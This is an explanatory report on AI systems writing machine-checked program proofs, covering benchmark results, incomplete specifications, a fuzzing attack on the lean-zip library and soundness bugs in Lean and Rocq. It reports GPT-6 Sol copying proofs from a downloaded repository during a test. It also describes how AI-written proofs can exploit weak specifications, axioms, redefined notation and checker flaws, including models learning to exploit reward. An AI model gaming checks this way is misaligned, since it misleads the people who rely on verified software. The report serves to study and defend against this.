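Several cheaper models can also do this work. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its lowest effort setting, proved all 50 theorems that had taken Opus the longest. In another run, GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first and proved 1,146, and Opus proved the remaining 179, at a total recorded cost of $643. The ability is recent. On a sample of ten theorems, the older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none at any effort setting, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at every setting except the lowest.

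VeriContest supplied the programs in both of these proof tests, so the perfect score measures only the ability to write proofs. Its theorems also set no limit on running time. The sites' judges only timed the reference programs on test inputs.

### One problem from code to invariant

Problem 7, Reverse Integer, asks for the digits of a 32-bit integer in reverse order, or 0 if the reversed number doesn't fit into 32 bits. The largest such integer is 2,147,483,647. The Rust program works like this, with "div" for division that drops the remainder:

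```
if x is the smallest 32-bit integer, return 0
cur := |x|;  res := 0
while cur ≠ 0 do
    res := res·10 + cur mod 10      (return 0 if this doesn't fit)
    cur := cur div 10
return −res if x < 0, otherwise res
```

The specification defines the right answer with a recursive function on natural numbers of any size:

```
rev(0, a) = a
rev(n, a) = 0                 if a·10 + n mod 10 > 2,147,483,647
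          = rev(n div 10, a·10 + n mod 10)    otherwise
```

For x ≥ 0 the program must return rev(x, 0), and for negative x it must return −rev(−x, 0).

Rust-Prover translates both texts into Lean, where every arithmetic operation returns either a result or an error, so an overflow that would crash the Rust program becomes an error value. A small test function calls the program, compares its output with the specification, and returns an error if they differ. The theorem to prove is then just that, for every 32-bit integer x, the test function returns "ok r" for some r. This rules out both crashes and wrong answers, since either would make the test function return an error.

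What remains is to find a loop invariant. Let R be the correct answer for |x|. The one that Opus 5.5 found states that `cur` and `res` are never negative and that

rev(*cur*, *res*) = R.

In other words, finishing the calculation from the current state would give the right answer. For x = 123, the pair (*cur*, *res*) goes through (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321), and `rev` returns 321 for each. One pass through the loop makes the same change as one recursive step of `rev`, so the equation stays true. At the end *cur* is 0, and since rev(0, *res*) = *res*, the program has computed R. If the result of a step doesn't fit, both the program and `rev` return 0.

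Opus 5.5 wrote the proof, about 150 lines of Lean, in about two minutes, and the third official check accepted it. The benchmark's Verus proof uses essentially the same invariant, plus an upper limit on `res` that the Lean proof didn't need.

This proof was easy to find partly because the specification follows the same steps as the program. The translation could also introduce errors, such as a weakened specification, which would make a proof worth less. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 658 of the translated specifications against the benchmark's correct and deliberately wrong outputs. They reviewed the others, though only a sample in some groups, and found none wrong or weaker than the original. They also ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every result matched the Rust program's.

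### Whole repositories

Real software consists of many functions that depend on one another, and a proof about one may need facts about the others. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on such software by translating the types, function signatures and specifications of 43 existing projects into Lean. Thirty of the projects are in Python and the others are in Dafny, Verus or Rocq. An agent has 90 minutes to write all the functions in a repository and prove all its specifications, 63 on average. In a second mode, the agent receives the functions and writes only the proofs. A repository counts as solved only if nothing remains unproved.

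| Agent's model | Code and proof | Proof only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

The best agent proved 87% of the individual specifications when it wrote the code itself. If its failures had been spread at random, it would almost never have completed a repository with 63 specifications. It completed 27 repositories because its failures were concentrated in a few others, where they often shared a cause.

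The clearest case is a savings contract for a blockchain. All four agents, in both modes, proved the same 17 specifications and failed to prove the same 6. Each of the 17 concerns a single call, for instance that depositing a negative amount fails, and an agent can prove it by going through the possible cases. The 6 concern every state the blockchain can reach, for instance that the balance recorded in the contract always equals the money it holds. Proving one of these requires an invariant that holds at the start and that every possible transaction preserves. Finding it is like finding a loop invariant, with the entire history of the system in place of the loop.

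Repositories that agents completed had about twice as much proof text as the others, and nearly all used lemmas that helped prove several specifications. Unsuccessful agents tended to try to prove each specification separately. They also settled on an implementation early and, when a proof got stuck, kept working on the proof instead of changing the code. In five cases, though, an agent chose a simpler algorithm than the original and proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when it had to use the original code. The replacements gave correct results but ran less efficiently.

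### Proving that a task is impossible

An agent may also fail because no program can meet the specification. Vero lets it prove this. The method depends on writing each specification as a condition *S*(*impl*) on an arbitrary implementation *impl*, instead of as a statement about one particular program. An agent can then submit a proof of any of these claims:

- **The supplied code is wrong.** The reference implementation violates at least one specification. This applies when the agent writes only the proofs.
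- **One specification is impossible.** There is no *impl* for which *S*(*impl*) holds.
- **Several specifications conflict.** Some implementation meets each of them separately, but none meets them all.

Suppose someone specifying a sorting program writes "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". One specification then requires each element of the output to be less than the next, and another requires the output to be a permutation of the input. A program can meet the first by always returning the empty list, or the second by returning its input unchanged. No program can meet both, because the input 3, 3 has no strictly increasing permutation. The agent needs only this input to prove that the specifications conflict, and the person who wrote them can use it to find the mistake.

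Ye, Lou and colleagues used these proofs while preparing the benchmark and found several errors that human reviewers had missed. Like a completeness proof, the mechanism can't detect when a consistent specification describes the wrong behavior.

### Newer results on large projects

The proof-only score on Vero has barely risen since. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, October 2026) reported that its system, CoCo-Prover, solved 26 of 43 repositories, one more than GPT-5.5's 25 in the same mode. CoCo-Prover records which lemmas depend on which, and decides for each open goal whether to try automatic tactics, write a proof, propose a shared lemma or look for a counterexample. Ordinary coding agents solved at most three repositories in the paper's tests. That result is compatible with GPT-5.5's 25, because the models differed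 and Yao and colleagues capped spending at $30 per task, whereas the GPT-5.5 runs had cost about $69 per repository.

Shared lemmas seem to help on small tasks too. When Yao and colleagues switched off the part of their system that proposes them, it solved 27 of 30 test problems instead of all 30 and cost 42% more. *VeriBase* (2026) collects such lemmas in advance. Its agents proved 3,835 of 4,191 small programs in Lean and extracted a library of 4,848 reusable definitions and theorems from the results.

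*SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso et al., 2026) directly measured how much agents depend on lemmas that others have already found. It removed the supporting lemmas from six verified Rust projects step by step, creating many versions of each task. The easiest version requires the agent to prove one missing lemma, and the last requires it to prove the main result with none of the original lemmas. GPT-6 Sol solved the last version for 52 of 60 main results. The other eight had at least 86 versions each and make up most of the test, so it reliably solved only 35% of all versions.

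The hardest example is Anvil, a project about controllers that manage clusters of computers. Its main theorem states that four controllers sharing a cluster behave safely and eventually reach a stable state. The proof uses 655 lemmas, and the agents succeeded only when nearly all of them were in place. Each attempt could cost at most $5, which may have limited GPT-6 Sol. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna never reached the cap and got hardly any further than Sol.

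Tests on published projects need to prevent models from copying the existing proofs. In a first run, GPT-6 Sol downloaded the original repository in 11 attempts and copied the missing proofs. Silva, Afonso and colleagues discarded that run and cut off internet access. Without that access, GPT-6 Sol's successful proofs restated only 11% of the removed lemmas, so it had mostly devised its own proofs.

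Agents do much better on single theorems from large projects when the surrounding lemmas are available. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) gave standard coding agents 100 theorems from 11 Lean repositories. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex proved 93 to 100 of them under the benchmark's rules, depending on the model and effort setting. Under a stricter rule about which axioms a proof may use, they proved 82 to 89.

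AI systems can write larger proofs with more time and some help. Lwin reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote a proof of about 28,600 lines in 233 files, with strategic guidance from a person. The same model took several days to write the similarly long proof for the Djinnlang translator. A failure within a limit of 90 minutes or $5 therefore doesn't show that the model can't write a proof.

### What happens to proofs when the code changes

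Vero and the other tests end once the first version passes, but programmers keep changing their code, often by refactoring it, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, made 458 refactorings of Verina programs. Lean confirmed that each new program returns the same result as the old one on every input. Mandiga and Li then checked each old proof, unchanged, against the new program.

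Moving part or all of a function's code into a helper function broke most proofs. Only 4% of the benchmark's human-written proofs and 13–27% of those by three specialised language models still worked afterwards. Swapping the two sides of an addition or reversing an "if" broke fewer, leaving 44% of the human proofs and 68–72% of the models' proofs working.

These proofs fail because they refer to the text of the program. A typical human-written proof begins with the command `unfold f`, which replaces the function `f` by its definition so that later steps can work on the formula inside. After the change, the definition of `f` is just a call to the helper, so the later steps have nothing to work on. Adding the helper's name to the command often fixes this. Such single-name edits repaired 109 of the 139 failed proofs to which they applied.

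The comparison between people and models covers only 21 to 25 short programs, and the human authors hadn't written their proofs to remain valid after changes. The models were open, with at most 32 billion parameters, and none could prove more than a sixth of the original tasks. The study therefore provides little evidence about the strongest current models, or about larger changes such as a new algorithm.

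The checker rejects the new version until someone repairs the proof. For a small function, an agent can run the loop again for about a dollar. In a large project, the cost depends on how many other proofs depend on the function's code. In Dafny and Verus, callers' proofs normally rely only on the function's specification, so they stay valid. In Lean, programmers can get the same benefit by proving once that the function meets its specification and using only that theorem elsewhere.

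For a pure refactoring, the agent can also keep the old proof and prove that the new function equals the old one. Ye, Ghai and colleagues did this when they had agents speed up programs. Every theorem about the old function's results then holds for the new one. A proved time limit doesn't carry over, so the agent has to prove it again for the new function.

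## What gets through when the specification is incomplete?

A checked proof shows only that a program is one of those the specification allows, so the customer is safe only if they would be happy with every such program. If the specification allows a program the customer would not be happy with, the AI system can deliver it with a valid proof. The opposite mistake, excluding a program the customer would be happy with, only causes a needless rejection.

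Deleting a requirement never makes *A* smaller. Suppose somebody specifies sorting but forgets the permutation clause, so that the output only has to be in order. This program now qualifies:

```
sort(xs) = []
```

Suppose a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that discards the customer's data and always returns the empty list meets it, because the empty list has no element greater than the next one. The program halts at once on every input and meets any limit on the number of comparisons, because it makes none. Its proof is much shorter than the proof for insertion sort.

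Patching such a hole can take several rounds. In *VeriScale*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that exploit weak specifications, including seven false "insertion sorts". One returns the empty list. Requiring the output to be as long as the input excludes it, but still allows another of the seven, which returns a list of zeros of the right length. Also requiring every element of the output to occur in the input excludes the zeros, but not a program that repeats the input's first element, turning 3, 1, 3, 2 into 3, 3, 3, 3. The permutation clause excludes all three. If the specification instead lacked the "in order" clause, a program could return the input unchanged or reversed, as two others of the seven do.

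### Why it matters who writes the program

A careful person who writes a sorting program is trying to sort, and the specification serves as a second check. A weak specification does damage only if the person makes a mistake it doesn't rule out. The weakness can go unnoticed for years because everyone who works from the specification writes a program that sorts.

An AI system that optimises only for acceptance will take any program that passes, and programs that exploit a gap in the specification are often the easiest to prove. Suppose one attempt in 100 yields a trivial program that exploits the gap, and one in 1,000 yields a real sorting program with a finished proof. If the system retries until the checker accepts something, it will deliver the trivial program ten times out of eleven. Retrying makes the system more likely to complete a hard proof, but also more likely to find a gap.

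A hostile author can look for the program that does the most harm and attracts the least attention among those the specification allows. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, they could submit a program that sorts every list but silently drops the number 48,213, which might be somebody's account number. The proof would be valid, and ordinary test lists would almost never contain that number. A specification that passes the uniqueness test described earlier rules this out because it allows only one output for each input.

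### Five kinds of gap

- **A missing clause.** Consider a program that must decide whether a list is a rotated sorted list, such as 3, 4, 1, 2. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* gives the example of a draft specification that requires only this: if the answer is "true", the list is a rotated sorted list. A program that always answers "false" meets it. The draft should have said "if and only if".
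- **A precondition that is never true.** Suppose a specification for finding a number in an array requires the array to be in strictly ascending order, and a later editor adds that the number must occur at least twice. No array meets both conditions, so every program that halts meets the specification, including one that always returns 7. Verifying a program that calls this one would expose the mistake, because the proof that the call passes a permitted input would fail.
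- **Side effects outside the model.** A specification that relates only input and output doesn't stop a program from also sending the customer's list to a stranger. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, deliberately leave exceptions and memory layout out of their specifications. The programming language can close part of this gap. In Lean, an ordinary function from lists to lists has no access to files or the network.
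- **Wrong assumptions about the environment.** A proof that a database never loses an entry may assume that data are on the disk once the operating system reports them as saved. If the system reports this too early, a power cut can destroy an entry although the proof is valid.
- **Aims nobody can formalise.** A company may want its chatbot never to mislead anyone. But a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, and nobody has a formal definition that covers such cases.

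### An attack on a proved compression library

The zlib rewrite lean-zip, which de Moura presented as a verified program, shows several of these gaps in real software. Ten AI agents wrote the library and its proofs. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer had another agent, running Claude, attack the library over a weekend. The programmer first removed all theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up early on code it knew to be proved.

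Claude mainly used fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. Sixteen fuzzers completed 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours, using tools that detect invalid memory access. Claude also wrote 48 attack files modelled on known weaknesses of zlib. It found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code, but it found two serious bugs, both in code that nobody had proved anything about.

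The first bug was in lean-zip itself, in the part that reads ZIP archives. A ZIP file records how much compressed data it contains, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure against the file's size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore made the program run out of memory and crash. An attacker could use this to make a service unavailable to its users, which is called a denial of service. The standard unzip program checks the figure first.

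The second bug was in Lean's runtime, a C++ library that manages memory for Lean programs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It computes this sum as a 64-bit number, which starts again from 0 after 2<sup>64</sup> − 1. If a file's stated size is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and copies the file's contents into them, overwriting the memory beyond. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

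The absence of memory errors in the Lean code is weaker evidence for the proofs than it seems. Lean prevents most such errors in ordinary code, with or without proofs, and Claude credited Lean's type system in its own assessment. The theorems are also about whether the library compresses correctly, which fuzzing for crashes can't show.

Even the library's main theorem, that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, is an incomplete specification. It would hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, so the theorem alone allows a library that compresses nothing. It also allows a private format that no other program can read. And it covers only data the library itself has compressed, while an attacker would send a file made by other means. The real library is better specified than this, because other proofs cover parts of the standard format.

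A specification can't require a compressor to shorten every input. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> inputs of *n* bits but only 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 shorter strings, so two inputs would have to share a compressed form, and the decompressor couldn't tell them apart. The specification can instead require the shortest encoding that a given format permits, as Henniger and colleagues did for their compressor.

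### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Systems with human-written proofs have failed in similar places. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found through code review and testing in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each of these three programs runs across several computers and came with machine-checked proofs. Some bugs crashed servers, some returned wrong results to clients, and some invalidated the proved guarantees.

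All 16 bugs were at the boundaries of the verified code: in the specification, the tools around the verifier, or the "shim", a layer of unverified code that connects the program to the operating system. Fonseca and colleagues found none in the protocols, the verified core that coordinates the computers, although they spent more than eight months looking there.

MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* point out that a specification may promise too little or too much, and mention the question of whether a server handles each request at most once. Suppose a client asks a bank's server to pay out 100 euros, the network loses the reply, and the client asks again. If the specification doesn't require at-most-once handling, a fully verified server may pay twice.

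### How well AI systems write specifications

The method relies on people to supply the specification, but they will often ask an AI system to draft it. *Verus-SpecGym* measures how well this works on 581 Codeforces problems. It makes Verus specifications executable and tests whether each one accepts valid inputs and right answers and rejects invalid inputs and wrong answers. In one example, the task is to find the leftmost position of 20 in the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, counting from 0. The answer is 1, but a specification that only requires the array to contain 20 at the returned position also accepts 3.

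Some of the tests come from "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs. For 77.8% of the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test. The other leading models did so for 51.1–57.8%, and open models for 21.5–25.5%. A language model used to judge the specifications missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught, so it is no substitute for such tests.

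Scores depend heavily on how hard the tests are. For the Verina tasks, Bai and colleagues had a stronger model write programs that return wrong results but still satisfy specifications written by several older models. They added these wrong results to the tests, raising the average number of wrong outputs per task from about 13 to 1,114. GPT-5.5's score for specifications fell from 68.78% to 44.44%, while its score for programs fell only from 96.83% to 86.24%. The benchmark's paper, *VERINA*, had reported a specification score of 52.3% for the best early model, OpenAI's o3, on the original, easier tests.

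A failed test doesn't always mean a dangerous gap. The tests also require a specification to reject invalid inputs, so one that accepts extra inputs fails, even though accepting them only means the program must give right answers in more cases.

LeetProof, the system in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, did much better on Verina. It drafts a specification with about ten test cases, checks the two against each other, and revises. Of 188 specifications written this way, 150 were provably equivalent to the benchmark's own. The LeetProof team examined the other 38 by hand and judged only five to be LeetProof's errors, which gives an accuracy of about 97%. The 97% depends partly on the team's judgement, but the equivalence proofs alone give 80%. LeetProof used GPT-5.2, an older model than GPT-5.5, so checking and revising seem to help a great deal.

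Yang and colleagues report a much lower figure for specifications in Rocq. The best model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview from late 2025, succeeded on 28% of 164 small problems. But 22% of its specifications didn't compile, and the others counted only if a model could prove that they accept every right answer in the tests. Expert-written specifications passed that proof test only 30% of the time, so the study measures the models' skill with Rocq more than their grasp of the tasks.

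Faulty test software can also distort the scores. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 469 cases in which specifications written with GPT-5.6 Sol had failed Verina's tests. In 357 of them, the test software itself had reported an error.

Contest problems come with precise descriptions, which ordinary software often lacks. *FVSpec* (2026) started from 7,413 tests in which engineers on open-source Python projects had stated a general property for a program to satisfy. AI agents turned 35% of these into formal statements in Lean. Their median score for faithfulness to the original's structure was 0.65.

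### Specifications written by people

People's specifications have gaps as well. In December 2025, the company Harmonic had its AI system Aristotle try to prove that each of Verina's 189 reference programs meets its reference specification. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, the system proved this for 160 programs and disproved it for 23 by finding counterexamples.

One counterexample concerns a program that returns the *k* most frequent numbers in a list. In the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4, both 4 and 1 occur twice. The specification requires tied numbers to come in order of first appearance, so for *k* = 2 the answer must be 4, 1, but the program returns something else. Harmonic blames the specification's rule for ties, but a disproof shows only that the program and the specification conflict, not which is wrong.

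Proof attempts of this kind can't detect a specification that is too weak, because a correct program also meets it. For example, insertion sort can be proved to return a sorted list whether or not the specification also requires that list to be a permutation of the input. The LeetProof team looked for weak specifications by searching for a second answer that the specification would accept. They found 16 faulty specifications in Verina and 18 faulty entries in CLEVER, a similar collection of 161 tasks. In 28 of these 34 cases, the postcondition was too weak. Nine minutes on a laptop were enough to find 13 of the faults in Verina.

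Nair and colleagues describe another fault in CLEVER, in the specification for the area of a triangle:

*a* = 0 ⇒ (*result* = 0 ∧ (*a* ≠ 0 ⇒ 2·*result*/*a* = *h*))

Here *a* is the base and *h* is the height. The second condition was meant for triangles with a nonzero base, but it is inside the part that applies only when the base is 0, so it never has any effect. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, the specification accepts an area of 999.

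### Finding the gaps first

The easiest remedy is to test the specification on outputs it must reject. For the input 3, 1, 3, 2, a sorting specification should reject the empty list, the list 1, 2, 3 and the unchanged input as outputs. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) does this systematically by splitting the user's request into small requirements and writing separate tests for each. The system can then trace a failed test to its requirement and repair only the corresponding clause.

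Such tests have to cover the precondition too, as Nair and colleagues show with a simple task: for any integer *x*, return some integer *y* greater than *x*. They wrote several specifications for it, most of them deliberately flawed, and measured three things:

| Precondition | Postcondition | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | *y* > *x* | 100% | 100% | 100% |
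| none | *y* ≥ *x* | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| none | *y* = *x* + 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| *x* > 0 | *y* > *x* | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| never true | *y* > *x* | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last specification gets perfect scores for its postcondition even though it lets a program return anything. The third is stricter than necessary but harmless, since every program that meets it does the task correctly. The study didn't measure how often AI systems write preconditions that are too narrow.

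Testing can miss an error in a specification if the generated test cases happen to satisfy the incorrect requirements, as they did for three of LeetProof's specifications.

A second remedy is to have two authors write specifications independently. An AI system then tries to prove that the two have the same preconditions and accept the same outputs for every permitted input. If one author of a sorting specification forgets the permutation clause, the proof fails, because that specification accepts an empty output for the input 3 and the other doesn't. Comparing LeetProof's specifications with Verina's in this way helped to reveal three faults in Verina that testing alone had missed. The comparison took about eight hours, while the tests took nine minutes. It also doesn't help if both authors misunderstand the request in the same way, which seems especially likely if both are copies of one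 model.

Many users can't read a formal specification, so they can't tell whether it matches what they want. Astrogator checks AI-written code in Ansible, a language administrators use to configure computers. It expresses the user's request in a formal language that resembles English, the user confirms it, and a verifier checks the code against it. On 21 tasks, the verifier approved correct code in 83% of cases and recognised incorrect code in 92%. The restated request can be short because a separate knowledge base supplies the technical details of each system, but the knowledge base must also be correct.

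A user can easily confirm a restatement of the specification that is still incomplete. For example, "Sort the customers by age" leaves open the order of customers who are the same age. Showing the user a few accepted outputs would help, because a list with Cem before Ann, who is the same age, raises the question of how to order ties.

Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* argues that, for a messy real-world application, writing a complete specification is often a much harder and longer task than writing the program, so demanding a proof shifts the difficulty instead of removing it.

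### Can proofs cover the physical world?

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal also covered machines that act in the physical world, such as drones and DNA synthesisers. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs won't provide strong guarantees there in the near term, because a proof applies to a mathematical model and the available models of the world are too rough.

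Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that the landing software was free of certain internal bugs. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or what would happen if a transistor failed. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

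Proving that a DNA sequence can't harm anyone would be far harder. Dickson thinks it would require simulating a whole human body over several years, along with detailed measurements of the body's initial state. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with such a proof, a buyer would have to establish that the physical machine matches the design in the proof, with no hidden parts or manufacturing defects.

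In a comment above the text of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one commenter objects that the proposal was only for synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Software could enforce that by comparing each requested sequence with a list. The objection is correct, but the narrower claim is easier to prove only because it covers less. The software would still allow a dangerous new virus that isn't on the list.

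Omohundro replied to Dickson, agreeing with most of the specific points but not with the conclusion. Engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones so that their safety is provable. The fundamental laws of physics are known well enough for everyday conditions, and engineering disciplines already have formal models built on them. Nor does a proof have to simulate what a system will do. Omohundro's example is an oscillator, such as a mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*. With position *x* and velocity *v*, its energy

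*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

never changes. The first term can't be negative, so *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*), no matter how long the mass swings.

Other commenters doubted that anyone would find such a simple law for a neural network. Omohundro accepted that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail, but argued that people can still limit them and prove that they stay within those limits. Another objection was that knowing the fundamental laws doesn't give engineers usable models. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and often rely on measurements instead of deriving everything from basic physics.

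One commenter argues that, even in a world made up entirely of software, a program could send somebody else's database server a series of ordinary requests that together trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might contact, including any undiscovered bugs in them. Proving that a program resists attack is much easier, because that concerns only the program's own behaviour.

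When others pressed the point, Omohundro described the narrower goal of protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI, through software without security holes, sound cryptography, and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. This is close to the position of Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a prominent sceptic. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds dismisses proofs about the effects of DNA as far beyond current science, but broadly supports using AI to write verified software, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

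In the same exchange, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and he predicted that this would make verified safety practical. AI systems have since passed that level. But Dickson had already granted that AI would help with the proofs. He thought the main obstacles were writing the specification, modelling the world and measuring its current state.

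## Can an AI-written proof fool the checker?

Yes, in July 2026 an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture passed both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, a second kernel written independently by another programmer. Even a complete specification doesn't protect against this, because a contradiction can be used to prove that any program meets it. Lean's developers released a fix the day they received the report. Less than four months later, they certified the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

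### Why so much depends on the kernel

A proof assistant such as Lean is a large program. It includes an elaborator, which turns what the author types into a fully explicit form, and many tactics, which are procedures that build parts of a proof. Bugs in this code are mostly harmless because the kernel rechecks every step of its output. If a faulty tactic concludes *y* ≤ *x* from *x* ≤ *y* while proving `insert` correct, the kernel rejects the proof because no rule of logic allows that step.

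Kernels differ greatly in size. The MetaMath verifier mentioned earlier has 300 lines, and the kernel of HOL Light, a proof assistant with a very simple logic, has about 500. Lean's official kernel has several thousand lines of C++, and Rocq's has tens of thousands of lines of OCaml. The two larger kernels can evaluate recursive functions in the middle of a proof and handle definitions of new data types, and Rocq's also contains the termination check. HOL Light leaves these tasks to tools outside the kernel, which must justify them in elementary steps. After the Collatz episode, Lawrence Paulson, who co-created the proof assistant Isabelle, questioned the larger design in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, but added that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

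Dafny and Verus have no small kernel, so their users also have to trust the solver Z3, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and the translation of programs and specifications into its input. Some solvers can output a proof for a small separate checker. Users then no longer have to trust the solver, but they still have to trust the translation.

### Unproved assumptions, changed statements and soundness bugs

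A proof can depend on something nobody has proved. Lean lets anyone declare an axiom, so an AI system could assert that its program sorts every list and then "prove" the specification in one line. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, because the specification follows from the axiom. The placeholder `sorry` has the same effect, because Lean treats it as an axiom. Lean's command for listing the axioms a proof uses reveals both. Ordinary proofs use at most Lean's three standard axioms, one of which states that two propositions are equal if each implies the other.

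The security company Trail of Bits found a subtler case in September 2026 while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean can shorten a proof by running compiled code and trusting the answer. For one low-level string function, the compiled code disagreed with the logical definition, which is a contradiction. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses that contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The error wasn't in the kernel, and the reliance on compiled code was visible in the proof's axiom list, where it always adds an extra axiom. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the disagreement within five days.

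A proof can also be valid while its statement means something other than it seems to, because a Lean file can redefine notation. Suppose a submitted file redefines ≤ so that every integer is less than or equal to every other. Every list then counts as sorted, and a program that returns its input unchanged meets the sorting specification as written. In the Lean users' discussion *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) gave an example in which the standard tools of the time all displayed "1 + 0 = 0" as a theorem because the file had changed what the plus sign meant.

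A formal proof can differ from its English description even when no one intends to deceive. OpenAI released its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 as a paper with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed a month later that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but anyone who read only the paper would have studied an argument that Lean had not checked.

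A soundness bug is a mistake in the checker that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. This is the most serious failure because the axiom list looks normal and the statement means what it should.

### Rules for accepting untrusted proofs

AI systems can learn to exploit flaws in a checker without anybody intending it. Rute was writing after a proof-writing model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had triggered a bug outside the kernel with a proof that used only everyday tactics. Lean reported success although the theorem had never reached the kernel. Another participant in the discussion, who wrote a checking tool called SafeVerify, pointed out that in training by trial and error the checker determines the reward. A model that stumbles on a flaw is rewarded for using it and so learns to use it again.

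The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, therefore distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks. With independent and verified checkers added, the defences are:

| Defence | What it catches | What users still have to trust |
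|---|---|---|
| List of permitted axioms | unproved assumptions, `sorry`, reliance on compiled code | the statement, the kernel, and that the file hasn't tampered with Lean |
| Rechecking stored proofs in a new process | theorems that bypassed the kernel | the statement, the kernel, the format of the stored files |
| Statement fixed in advance | redefined notation and swapped theorems | the people who wrote the statement |
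| Isolated build | code that attacks the checker or the computer | the isolation |
| Second kernel | bugs that only one kernel has | that no proof exploits flaws in both |
| Verified checker | mistakes in the parts with a proof | the assumptions behind that proof |

The build must be isolated because Lean runs the author's tactics and other code while it processes a file, and that code can read and write files on the computer. A hostile submission could therefore alter the copy of Lean that is supposed to check it.

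A tool called comparator, which the FRO launched in June 2026, combines several of these defences. For the sorting program, a person would first write a file like this, in which the dots mark gaps for the AI system to fill:

```
def sort (xs : List Int) : List Int := ...

theorem sort_correct (xs : List Int) :
    InOrder (sort xs) ∧ Permutation xs (sort xs) := ...
```

Comparator then builds the submission in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer, and exports the definitions and proofs as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it runs the kernel on this data and checks that the proved statement matches the one in the person's file. The export contains nothing that could run, so a malicious tactic can't influence these checks.

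The comparison is harder for programs than for pure mathematics. A theorem about `sort` depends on what `sort` does, and the AI system supplies its code. Rute worried that one could no longer tell whether the theorem was "the same". SafeVerify's developer replied that this is how it should work. The type of `sort` stays fixed, and the theorem has to hold for whatever program the AI system supplies. However, the definitions of `InOrder`, `Permutation` and ≤ must be the person's own, and it is still necessary to search for forbidden keywords such as `partial`.

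### The soundness bugs of 2026

In 2026, researchers using Claude found seven soundness bugs in Rocq. Lean had a similar series of bug discoveries from July on. The first Lean bug, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, was relatively harmless. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), only code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such code already had cruder ways of getting a bad proof accepted.

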